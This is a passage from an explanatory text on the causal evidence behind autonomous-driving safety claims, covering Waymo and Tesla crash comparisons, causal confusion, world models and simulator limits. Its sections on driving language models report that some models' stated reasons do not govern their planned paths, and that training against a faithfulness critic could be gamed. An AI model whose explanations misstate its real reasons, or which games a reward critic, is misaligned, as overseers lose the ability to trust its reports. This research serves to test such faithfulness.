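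Newer cars have better brakes and warning systems, so part of the benefit might come from the vehicle. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined this using liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14 per cent fewer damage claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than average. Vehicle age and any differences between the owners of new and old cars therefore explain only a little of the gap.

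### Empty cars and other road users

A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has no occupants who could be injured. In Jang's data, 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes Jang compared for severity, someone was injured in 14 per cent of those with an empty driverless car, 44 per cent of those with an occupied one and 66 per cent of those with a human driver. If all the driverless cars had been occupied and 44 per cent of their crashes had caused an injury, there would have been about 1.6 times as many injury crashes. As a rough guide, that would lower Waymo's 82 per cent to 72 per cent.

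Whether to make this correction depends on whether the question is about injuries or about driving quality. Removing the driver does prevent injuries, but it isn't evidence of better driving. The airbag figures are more useful for judging the driving, because Waymo says its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

A cautious car might also cause crashes, for instance by braking so abruptly that the driver behind hits it. Waymo's record is weakest on rear-end collisions. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes compared with 169 expected, while at intersections it had 15 compared with 404. But 88 is still only about half the expected number, and IIHS found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit one another, so any crashes the cars' caution causes are fewer than the crashes the cars prevent.

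The comparison leaves out some harm to others. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also omit untouched vehicles. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, that crash isn't counted. Waymo cars have also impeded emergency vehicles and passed stopped school buses, according to Smart Cities Dive. Delaying an ambulance can lead to a death without any collision.

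Robotaxis may also add traffic. Waymo argues that crashes would rise overall only if its service increased total driving by more than 80 per cent. Its figures support a stronger claim for trips that replace human driving, where injury crashes would increase only if Waymo drove more than 5.6 miles for each human mile it replaced. But trips that replace a walk or a bus ride can add crashes from the first mile.

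### Software that changes during the study

Waymo's total combines many software releases. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues acknowledge in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that an all-time total becomes less informative about the current release as miles accumulate.

Suppose a new release doubled the injury crash rate for 10 million miles, so that the fleet had about 13 injury crashes instead of 7. Adding these to the existing total would only change the reduction from 82.1 to 81.6 per cent. A rolling window of only the latest miles would show the change much sooner, though with so few crashes, chance could affect the result. Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing several windows and choosing them before the analysis, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

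### Tesla's Autopilot

When the raw difference is smaller, an adjustment can remove most of it. Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human must supervise it, so it is driver assistance, not an autonomous system. In Tesla's quarterly reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, its cars had 43 per cent fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than when people drove them with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

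Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, asked how much of this came from the roads. People used Autopilot mainly on freeways, which accounted for 93 per cent of its miles but only 30 per cent of the miles without it. In a large study of American volunteers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on freeways. If we set the freeway rate to 1 and assume that Autopilot has no effect at all, the expected rates are:

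With Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

Without Autopilot: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The choice of roads alone would therefore make Autopilot's crash rate 37 per cent lower, or 1.07/1.71 times the rate without Autopilot. The observed rate was 0.57 times the rate without Autopilot. Dividing 0.57 by 1.07/1.71 gives 0.91, so a reduction of about 9 per cent remains after adjusting for road choice. Goodall's own result is a 10 per cent reduction.

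Even that remainder depends on how dangerous other roads are assumed to be and on what counts as a crash. If other roads were 2.5 times as dangerous as freeways, Autopilot would come out 6 per cent worse, and if they were 1.5 times as dangerous, 26 per cent better. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. In the volunteer study, airbags inflated about as often per mile on freeways as elsewhere, so by that measure road type would explain none of the gap, but that finding rests on only about nine crashes. Goodall used a broader category of crash that seemed closest to Tesla's.

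Driver age affects comparisons between Teslas and other cars. Goodall calculated that adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners would raise the company's reported crash rates by 11 per cent. A full comparison with the general public was impossible because Tesla's threshold for counting an event as a crash was unclear.

In January 2023, Tesla revised its past reports and merged its two groups without Autopilot, one with active safety features and one without. In *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), Goodall shows that the merged group's crash rate is close to the old rate for cars without active safety features. This is surprising because automatic emergency braking switches itself on at the start of every drive. Goodall considered several explanations but could not confirm any from the published data. Over the same quarters as before, Autopilot's average raw advantage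 grows from 43 to 62 per cent, almost entirely because the comparison group changed.

### New cities, deaths and design features

Waymo's much larger advantage is harder to explain away, but the evidence for it covers only the places and software studied. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026) suggested that the IIHS results could reassure hesitant residents. Philadelphia was not in the study, and none of the cities in Waymo's comparison has appreciable snow. Analysts can calculate a human benchmark for Philadelphia from local records, but reweighting miles from Phoenix cannot show how the software handles a snow-covered lane. IIHS also had no driverless freeway miles to study, although freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

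Deaths are still too rare for Waymo to publish a comparison for deaths alone. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with a benchmark of 58. Deaths are a small part of that category, so a fleet could prevent many serious injuries without reducing deaths by the same proportion.

Crash totals also cannot show which part of the design prevents crashes. In Jang's analysis, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The software may judge gaps in traffic better than people do, the sensors may detect oncoming cars sooner, or the route planner may avoid such turns. Any of these could produce the difference, but only the first two would help where the turn is unavoidable. Waymo could test these explanations by changing the route planner in randomly chosen cars, or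 by replaying the same turns in simulation with one sensor switched off.

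## Does a learned component respond to the right causes?

A driving network can do well in tests by relying on something that merely accompanies the true cause. It then fails when one occurs without the other, and engineers can't foresee this from a good record if the two have always occurred together. To find out what a network depends on, engineers have to change one thing at a time and see whether its behaviour changes.

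### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that learns to drive by predicting, from camera images, what a human driver did at each moment. The images include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a pedestrian, but the network may learn to brake in response to the light. The light is an effect of braking, so when this network drives by itself, nothing prompts it to start braking. An identical network that cannot see the dashboard has to respond to the pedestrian, and it drives well.

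The faulty rule can be very accurate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the camera takes ten pictures a second. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only 2 of every 600 pictures, one when the driver starts braking and one when the driver stops. The rule is 99.7 per cent accurate, but a car that followed it would never brake.

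Engineers usually test a network on recordings that they kept out of its training. This doesn't expose the fault, because a human drove in those recordings too, so the light still came on at the right times. Adding more recordings of the same kind leaves the rule's accuracy at 99.7 per cent. It also adds examples of the moment when braking starts, from which a network could learn about pedestrians, but only one picture in 600 shows that moment. De Haan and colleagues studied this fault in simple control tasks and video games. All their networks made almost no errors on held-out demonstrations, but those that were given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never performed as well.

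They found the same pattern in an earlier study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but collided nearly twice as often when it drove. The recent path shows whether the car was already braking, much as the dashboard light does.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard in this example as a hidden confounder because it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. If an engineer intervenes by switching the light on or off without changing the street, a human driver's decision to brake stays the same, so the light is not a cause of that decision.

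De Haan and colleagues turned this idea into a method with four steps:

1. Divide the input into separate factors, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in the video game Pong.
2. Train one network that can act with any subset of the factors visible and the rest hidden.
3. Run it with different subsets and record the scores, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.
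4. Estimate how much each factor contributes, and keep the best subset.

Twenty factors have more than a million subsets, so the engineers need the fourth step to avoid trying them all. On two control tasks, the method found the true causes within tens of trial runs. Asking an expert did not work for the video games, and de Haan and colleagues had not yet tried the method on realistic driving. A street scene is much harder to divide into factors than a game of Pong. The trial runs would also have to take place in a simulator or on a closed track, because some subsets leave out pedestrians and a car relying on one of those could hit someone.

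### Removing what should not matter

Engineers can also test a finished network by altering its input. Yaacov and colleagues removed obstacles to explain a particular crash. Removing objects from many ordinary scenes can show whether a network generally depends on things it should ignore.

In *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo tested software that predicts a car's path from a map and the movements of surrounding road users. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user who influenced the car. To be cautious, the researchers treated a road user as relevant if any of the five had marked it. On average, only 13 per cent were relevant. The researchers then deleted the rest and ran the software again. The correct path should stay the same, because everything that influenced it is still there.

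Each model predicted six possible paths, and the researchers measured how far the best one was from the real path. For the model MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.38 to 0.40 metres, because the predictions improved in many scenes and got worse in others. The average size of the change, in either direction, was 0.14 metres per scene, or 38 per cent of the original error. Across the six versions of the software they tested, this figure ranged from 25 to 38 per cent. The error changed very little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as 8 metres.

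The models distinguished relevant from irrelevant road users. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by an average of 0.145 metres, while deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 metres.

A shift does not prove that a model had learned a false cause. Scenes with few road users are rare in the training data, so the models may have handled near-empty streets poorly. Some models also seemed to rely on parked cars to locate the road, even though their input included a map. The labels are also imperfect, because the researchers did not expect labellers to trace chains of influence, such as the first car in a queue making the fifth one brake.

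More training data made the models less sensitive, unlike in the brake-light example. This is probably because the number of cars in a distant car park varies from scene to scene, so a chance association with the driver's behaviour weakens with more scenes, whereas the brake light accompanies braking in every recording. Deleting random parked vehicles during training also reduced one model's shift from 25 to 22 per cent.

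Many newer systems plan a path directly from camera images, so researchers have to erase objects from the images to test them. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with three models that state a reason in words before they plan a path. In 425 cases, they erased the object the model had named as important, along with its shadow and reflections. The new reasons never treated the erased object as present, but the new path did not always match the new reason. In one case, the stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but no overall rate.

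*CausalDriveBench* instead asks models which objects matter. Some questions are about "distractors", visible objects that could not affect the car, such as a van parked well out of its way. On average, ten driving models were 6.8 percentage points more accurate about objects that mattered than about distractors, while three general-purpose models were 6.5 points more accurate about distractors. This suggests that training on driving encourages models to treat conspicuous objects as causes. The tendency may not affect how they drive, though, because accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting paths (−0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

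### Changing activations inside the network

A network calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Engineers can overwrite some of them during a run and see how the output changes. Everything else in the run stays the same, as in the paired TCAS simulations, so engineers can use the comparison to answer a counterfactual question about that particular case.

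*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an example from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network to predict legal moves and found that its activations contained a representation of the board. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. The network was therefore using the representation to predict moves.

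An engineer might find a pattern of activations in the shuttle's network that usually appears when a pedestrian is present. If suppressing the pattern stops the shuttle from braking, the pattern influenced braking in that scene. But the pattern might respond to any upright shape, or be absent for people in wheelchairs, so the engineer would need to test many different images. If suppressing the pattern has no effect, another pattern may be carrying the same information. Overwriting activations can also create combinations that no real image would produce, and the network's response to those may have little to do with its behaviour on the road.

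In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some changes to a driving model's activations shifted its planned path while hardly affecting its stated reason. A safety case can use tests like these to support a claim about how a detection leads to braking, but it needs other evidence of how reliably the network detects people.

### Do stated reasons influence the path?

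When a model writes "stop to yield to the pedestrian" and then stops, the text may not explain why it stopped. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, points out that some of them derive the text and the path separately from the same image. Even when the planner receives the text, it may learn during training to ignore the text, because going straight from image to path is easier. The image is then a confounder, and the text and path can agree without either influencing the other.

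Feng and colleagues measured how much the stated reason reveals about the planned path in 1,181 drives planned by Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA. A separate language model read only the stated reason and predicted whether the car would come to a stop within 6.4 seconds. It was right 84 per cent of the time, but always predicting "no stop" would have been right 75.5 per cent of the time. In 37 per cent of the drives, the stated reason was identical to one given in a drive with the opposite outcome.

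Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason influences its plan by replacing the reason and keeping everything else the same. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at Uber in *VLADriveBench*, using simulated driving on an empty road. They first checked that reinserting a model's own text changed nothing. The table shows how other texts changed the distance each model planned to cover.

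| Model | Text inserted as the reason | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 (next 2 s) | A pedestrian is ahead | −0.35 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (next 2 s) | A car is ahead | −0.39 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (next 2 s) | Accelerate | +0.08 m |
| ORION (next 3 s) | A reason the model had once given before braking | −0.44 m |
| ORION (next 3 s) | The same words in random order | −0.43 m |
| ORION (next 3 s) | The word "depicts", repeated | −0.85 m |

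Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text, while ORION, a model from another research group, responded to particular words regardless of their meaning. ORION would have looked better if Nguyen and colleagues had checked only whether words and actions agreed, because ORION's agreed at least 74 per cent of the time in every type of scene.

Manalu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using recordings of real drives. They changed the meaning of each model's stated reason and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For Alpamayo 1.5, the planned path moved 14 to 19 per cent as much as it did when they blanked out the cameras, which is not trivial because blanking the cameras is a drastic change. The most effective edit moved the end of the path about 2 metres more than a paraphrase did. ORION and a third model, AutoVLA, reacted far more to the removal of the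 text than to a change in its meaning.

Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction also poorly predicted its path. When its output described a move left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, about the rate expected by chance. This measure may understate the agreement, because a car that nudges left on a road curving right can still end up further to the right. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in about nine out of ten cases.

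In *CausalDriveBench*, contradictory reasons left Alpamayo 1.5's path unchanged, which seems to conflict with the other two studies. But that test used a single scene, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the text's influence depends on what the cameras show. They repeatedly inserted the false reason that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 then hit a simulated pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane. Without the inserted text, it stopped every time. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on real images, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the unfamiliar simulator probably gave the text more influence than it would have on a real road.

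These crashes also show that a faithful explanation can be dangerous, because an error in text that influences the path can cause a collision. Text with no influence on the path avoids this risk but is useless as an explanation. Whether the text influences the path therefore affects what a safety case can claim. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, another driving model, and lists commentary on the current driving scenario among its functions. A model could perform that function perfectly even if the commentary had no influence on its path, so an investigator would need separate evidence before treating the commentary as the reason for a manoeuvre.

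### Training reasons to match causes

Part of the problem is the examples from which models learn to give reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an earlier Alpamayo model, criticises existing examples for describing the scene without saying what caused the decision. Some cite events that happened after the decision, because the labellers had watched the whole video. For example, a labeller might write that the car slowed for a cyclist who only came into view afterwards. NVIDIA therefore built a "Chain of Causation" dataset, in which each reason is tied to a specific driving decision and includes only the factors that led to it.

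NVIDIA added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to the training of Alpamayo 1.5, partly to make the model's reasons and actions agree. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted reasons had three to five times as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1, and they attribute the increase to this training. But they also report that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues describe the added reinforcement learning as the only difference between the two models.

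A model can link its text more closely to its path without understanding causes better. Alpamayo 1.5 answered only 37 per cent of *CausalDriveBench*'s questions correctly, compared with 71 per cent for the general-purpose model it builds on. Random guessing would score about 46 per cent, so some of the shortfall may come from answers in an unusable format, which the benchmark counts as wrong.

Developers can also reward faithfulness directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) combines a reward for accurate paths with one for reasons that a separate critic model rates as faithful. A model trained this way might learn to satisfy the critic without relying on its reasons, so developers would still need to test it by replacing the text.

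Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, instead designed the system so that its description of the scene constrains its path. One model outputs statements about the scene, such as the colour of a traffic light or the distance to the car ahead. A fixed rule then rejects any path from a separate planner that contradicts those statements. Engineers can trace every rejection to a particular statement, even if that statement is wrong.

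On a set of difficult scenes, this check raised the planner's driving score by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. To test whether the facts were responsible, Jain and colleagues also altered paths in the same scenes without using any facts. The check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, which was within the margin of error. With perfectly accurate facts from maps and annotations, the advantage over the corresponding control was 3.6 points, which exceeded the margin of error. The gap between these two results probably reflects mistakes by the model that supplies the facts, which missed about a third of red lights in real images. When Jain and colleagues gave the same facts to two learned components instead of the fixed rule, they detected no benefit.

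### Must a robust system have learned the causes?

Richens and Everitt proved that a system that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof shows how to reconstruct the model by observing when the system changes its decision.

Suppose a system has to decide whether to warn that the shuttle's route is slippery. It scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it should warn when the probability of slippery paving is above one half. We can use its decisions to find θ, the causal probability that rain makes the paving slippery. We tell the system that rain will fall with probability p and that otherwise someone will dry the paving, so the probability of slippery paving is pθ. If we raise p gradually and the system starts to warn at p = 0.625, then 0.625 × θ = 0.5, so θ = 0.8. A system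 that had learned to associate umbrellas with slippery paving might warn if told that someone was handing out umbrellas on a dry day, and it would lose points.

Real systems are not perfect, so the theorem allows for regret, the gap between a system's average score and the best possible score. If the regret is at most δ, we can recover each probability in the causal model to within an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the example, a regret of up to 0.05 would place θ between 0.76 and 0.84.

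The theorem has several conditions:

- **The range of changes.** The system must cope with every "local" intervention on the environment and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value.
- **Dependence on the environment.** The best decision must vary with conditions, since a system that should always do the same thing has nothing to learn.
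- **No effect on the environment.** The decision must not alter the conditions that determine the score. Classifying an image meets this condition, but driving does not, because pedestrians react to the car.
- **Exceptions.** The result holds for almost all decision problems, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem.

Richens and Everitt expect they could drop the third condition. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on this, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

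Even without that condition, the operator could not use the theorem to certify a particular shuttle. To apply it, the operator would first have to show that the shuttle copes with all the changes, which is more than operators try to prove in most safety cases. Passing many tests is not enough, since the brake-light network also passes every test on recordings of human driving.

The regret is also an average, so it can hide rare dangers. If a shuttle handles wheelchair users badly but this changes the outcome of only one trip in 100,000, the regret may be tiny. Under the theorem, the learned model can omit causal links that have so little effect on the average score, even though a safety engineer would care about them a great deal. The theorem also doesn't establish where in the network the causal model is, or that an inspector could read it.

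The theorem is more useful to a safety assessor in reverse. If a system has a badly wrong model of something that affects its score, there must be some change in conditions that would make it perform poorly. For the brake-light network, disconnecting the dashboard light would be one such change.

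## Can a causal model be trusted when parts of the system were learned?

Engineers cannot count on finding a readable causal model inside a neural network, so they usually build their own model of the vehicle and its surroundings and include the network as one component. They can trust this model only if it predicts how the network will behave under changes that nobody has tried. Such predictions are harder to make for a learned component than for a brake or a valve.

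### Equations about pixels

A trained network is a set of equations that its makers know in full. Given the same image, it produces the same output, apart from tiny differences in computer arithmetic, so an engineer can find out what the shuttle's detector would have done with a different image by running it on that image. But the equations use pixel values and millions of fitted numbers, not "dark coat" or "pedestrian", which are the variables in the hazard analysis.

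Engineers usually get around this by treating the network as a black box inside a simulator, as Yaacov and colleagues did with their simulated car. An engineer changes a pedestrian's coat and records whether the shuttle brakes. This shows that the coat matters, but not how. Suppose one detector finds people by their contrast with the background and another by the brightness of their clothes. In front of a dark shopfront, both miss a person in a dark coat and detect a person in a light one. In front of a white wall, the first detects the person in the dark coat and the second doesn't. An engineer who tested only at the shopfront couldn't tell which detector the shuttle used, and so couldn't predict whether it would detect a person in a dark coat at the wall.

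Testing more backgrounds would distinguish between these two explanations but would not rule out others. The answers may also depend on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives an example in which the same lane-keeping network fails its test in two simulators and passes in a third. Running every test in several simulators reveals such differences, although simulators that give the same result could still share an error.

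### One description, many images

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on a large collection of American driving images. In the images labelled "clear" and "daytime", it detected 2,758 people and missed 1,484. A causal model whose only variables are weather and time of day treats all 4,242 people as the same case. Many of the missed people were probably far away or half hidden, but these two labels don't distinguish them from the others.

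The error that comes from replacing detailed images with a coarse description is called abstraction error. An invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose a causal model of the shuttle has a variable "occluded pedestrian", which covers two kinds of image. When a parked car hides a person's legs, the detector misses 2 per cent of people. When a shop awning hides the head and shoulders, it misses 30 per cent. On the test route, parked cars account for 90 per cent of the occlusion, so the measured miss rate for occluded pedestrians is

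0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 per cent

The operator now moves the shuttle to a market street where awnings account for half of the occlusion. The true rate there is 16 per cent, but the model still predicts 4.8 per cent, even though the detector has not changed and the original measurement was correct. More data from the old route would make the 4.8 per cent estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Nor is there a single answer to "what happens if we occlude the pedestrian?", because the effect depends on what blocks the view.

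Splitting the variable in two removes the error in this example. On a real street, each new category would contain further differences, and each split leaves less data per category. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, instead keep the coarse description and work with ranges:

1. From recorded runs, they build a model with a range for each probability, wide enough to contain the true value with a stated confidence.
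2. A computer program finds the highest chance of failure that any combination of values within the ranges allows.
3. They collect runs in the new setting and calculate the probability that the system's behaviour there lies within the ranges.

If the second step gives a failure chance of at most 1 per cent and the third gives a probability of 95 per cent, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of runs in the new setting will be safe. In the market street, the third step would reveal the problem, because the detector misses 16 per cent of occluded people there, which is outside the range of, say, 4 to 6 per cent from the old route. The engineer could widen the range to 2 to 30 per cent, which covers every mixture of cars and awnings, but the shuttle would then have to be safe even with a detector that misses 30 per cent of occluded people.

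Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated waypoint-following task and on "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a car has to gain momentum between two hills. A vision network estimated the car's position from images. The third step reliably distinguished familiar settings from altered ones. However, the method assumes that engineers know the control software and the physics exactly, which is true for mountain car but not for a crowded street.

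### Diagrams learned from driving logs

Experts can leave arrows out of a causal graph, so researchers have tried to find the arrows by computer, a process called causal discovery. One common method checks whether adding one car's past speed improves a prediction of another car's speed that already uses the second car's own past.

*Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (Howard and Kunze, 2023) tests ten causal discovery methods on driving scenes where the correct causal diagram is known. Two cars drive in line, and when the front one speeds up or slows down, the rear one does the same. A third car drives independently. The correct diagram therefore has one arrow, from the front car to the rear car. The test used 50 scenes from California, 3,395 from German motorways and a set of artificial scenes.

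Howard and Kunze scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of true arrows that a method finds with the share of its reported arrows that are true. Some methods came close to the perfect score of 1 on the artificial scenes, but the best score on real scenes was about 0.565. A method that always found the right arrow would score 0.67 if it added one false arrow each time and 0.5 if it added two. They call the performance on real scenes clearly unacceptable for automated driving.

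They suggest two main reasons for the gap, apart from noisier data. Real scenes typically lasted 30 seconds or less and contained a few interactions at most, whereas the artificial ones lasted 50 to 70 seconds and contained 12. The artificial driver also always reacted after half a second, while real drivers' reaction times vary.

Longer recordings would help with the shortage of interactions, but they would not account for causes that nobody measured. If both cars slow down for a traffic jam that is missing from the data, their speeds fall together whether or not the rear driver is watching the front car. Logs also don't cover situations that never arise. If the shuttle always slows down near a school, its logs contain no evidence of how children react to a fast shuttle.

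*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its diagrams, learned from driving scenarios, passed several statistical checks, but these compared the diagrams with the data they were learned from. Two diagrams with opposite arrows can fit the same data equally well, so a good fit may not show which variable is the cause. Another check added a randomly generated common cause to see whether the estimated effects changed. This tests whether the estimates are stable, but it cannot rule out a real common cause that is missing from the data.

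Simulation can replace some of the missing observations. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) first estimates what a driver seems to care about, such as speed, distance from the car ahead or changing lane. It then calculates what that driver would do in the recorded scene and in a copy of it where another car did not make its move. If the two plans differ enough, it infers that the move influenced the driver.

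The method scored 0.768 on 115 motorway scenes. This task was easier than the one in the earlier study because the method only had to identify which cars influenced each other, not the direction of influence, and one of the group's older methods scored higher. In one scene where a lane branched, the method found a link that was probably real, but only after predicting that a car would veer off the road. An investigator who saw only the finished diagram would not know that the link depended on an implausible prediction.

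Li and Ortiz (2026), in *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)*, apply causal discovery to dashcam data and offer the results as hypotheses for experts to consider. Treating them only as hypotheses is sensible for now. An engineer can test a suggested causal link on a closed track or in a simulator by changing only the suspected cause.

### Runs that do not repeat

A counterfactual calculation keeps the background factors the same as in the original event, which can be difficult even in a simulator. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a mobile robot that may pass a test and then fail the same test the next time. Possible reasons include rounding in the physics software, the order in which the computer handles events, and network delays.

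CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, has the same problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially inconsistent in this way. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA also doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles actually appeared. Two runs with the same settings may therefore contain different traffic without the analyst knowing.

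This noise affects what a replay can prove. Suppose the shuttle hits a pedestrian, and in a simulated re-run with new braking software it stops in time. The new software may have prevented the collision, or the re-run may have gone differently by chance. The analyst therefore runs each version 100 times and finds 60 collisions with the old software and 20 with the new. By the limits on the probability of necessity given earlier, the chance that the new software would have prevented the original collision is at least (60 − 20)/60, or 67 per cent, and could be as high as 100 per cent. Without the noise, a single re-run with the new software would have given a definite answer. The extra runs also take time. Scenarios in the 2025 study took an average of about 13 minutes to run, so 200 of them would occupy one computer for almost two days.

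Engineers can remove much of this noise by fixing the simulator's time step and storing its random numbers. But if all the simulated people draw these numbers from one list, a shuttle that brakes earlier may cause a pedestrian to make one extra decision. That decision uses up a number meant for the next driver, and every later decision changes. Giving each person a separate list prevents this.

Stored numbers cannot remove the effects of interaction. A shuttle that stops earlier may meet a cyclist who was not near the original collision, so even the people involved can change. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024) shows that structural causal models can represent a changing set of road users. A model of cyclists still has to predict what the cyclist would do, and the recording cannot confirm that prediction.

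### Learned simulators

Engineers increasingly use world models, learned models that predict what will happen next if the vehicle takes a given action. Many world models produce realistic video. These models learn largely from recordings, and *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recording shows the outcome only of the action someone took.

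The main example is a turn across oncoming traffic, where other drivers respond differently depending on whether the car waits, creeps forward or accelerates. In recordings, people may accelerate across mainly when an oncoming driver has already slowed to let them through. A world model could learn from this that oncoming drivers slow down whenever the car accelerates. A planner that relied on this model would underestimate the danger of accelerating. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that planners tend to favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically, so even a rare error of this kind can have a large effect on driving.

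Researchers have measured several such failures, mostly with robots. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a robot arm that succeeds with one sequence of movements and fails with an altered one, yet the model predicts a success-like outcome for the failing sequence. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), models that predicted success rates well could still be wrong about which failures occurred or when. They also often understated how much a change to the scene affected the robot's success. These faults are serious for hazard analysis because engineers need to know how a system fails and what makes failure more likely.

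In one version of the problem, called counterfactual collapse, a model predicts believable futures but fails to distinguish actions with different consequences. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) attributes this to training that rewards visual similarity. Two predicted videos may differ in only a few pixels even though a person is hit in one and not the other. Training a model to separate the results of different actions raised the success rate on one simulated task from 65.1 to 74.6 per cent. The paper also proposes a way to check other models for the fault, but to use it engineers need examples with known results for each action, which are hard to obtain when the action is dangerous.

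A simpler mistake can have a similar effect. In *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026), a navigation model received commands in a different format from the one used in training. Each extra 10 degrees of commanded turn then produced only about 7.4 degrees of turn in the predicted video. With the correct format, the predicted turn rose to about 9.7 degrees.

Questions about a particular recorded drive raise a further difficulty. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a recording in which a car emerges from a side street. The question is what the camera would have shown if the vehicle carrying it had accelerated. The emerging car should still be there. But a world model normally receives only the new action and the video up to the moment of the change, which don't reveal that a car was about to emerge. Predicting from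 these inputs alone skips the first step of Pearl's method, which is to infer the background factors from what happened.

Zhang and colleagues tested two world models on 186 such cases in CARLA. They scripted the other vehicles' movements, so re-running the simulation gave the correct answer. A prediction scored 0 if it resembled a run in which the event never happened and 1 if it matched the correct re-run. Average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.38, depending on the model and the method of comparing images. When the researchers transferred what the recording had shown into the new camera view and let the models fill in the rest, the averages rose to 0.64–0.70.

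The improvement supports the diagnosis, but each prediction covered only one second. The method corrects the recorded car's position in the new view but doesn't change its behaviour, so it can't show whether the other driver would have waited for a faster vehicle.

A conventional simulator avoids some of these problems because its physical equations can come with stated limits. The limits of a learned simulator depend on its data, and realistic video can hide errors in its physics or causal structure. *Towards Safe World Models* also warns that a learned simulator provides weaker evidence if it isn't independent enough of the software under test. For example, if both were trained on recordings with no children on scooters, the driving software may handle scooters badly and the simulator may never generate one.

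### What retraining changes

Retraining the shuttle's detector can change how it responds to every kind of image, whereas replacing a worn brake pad changes little else about the shuttle. An effect measured before retraining may therefore differ afterwards.

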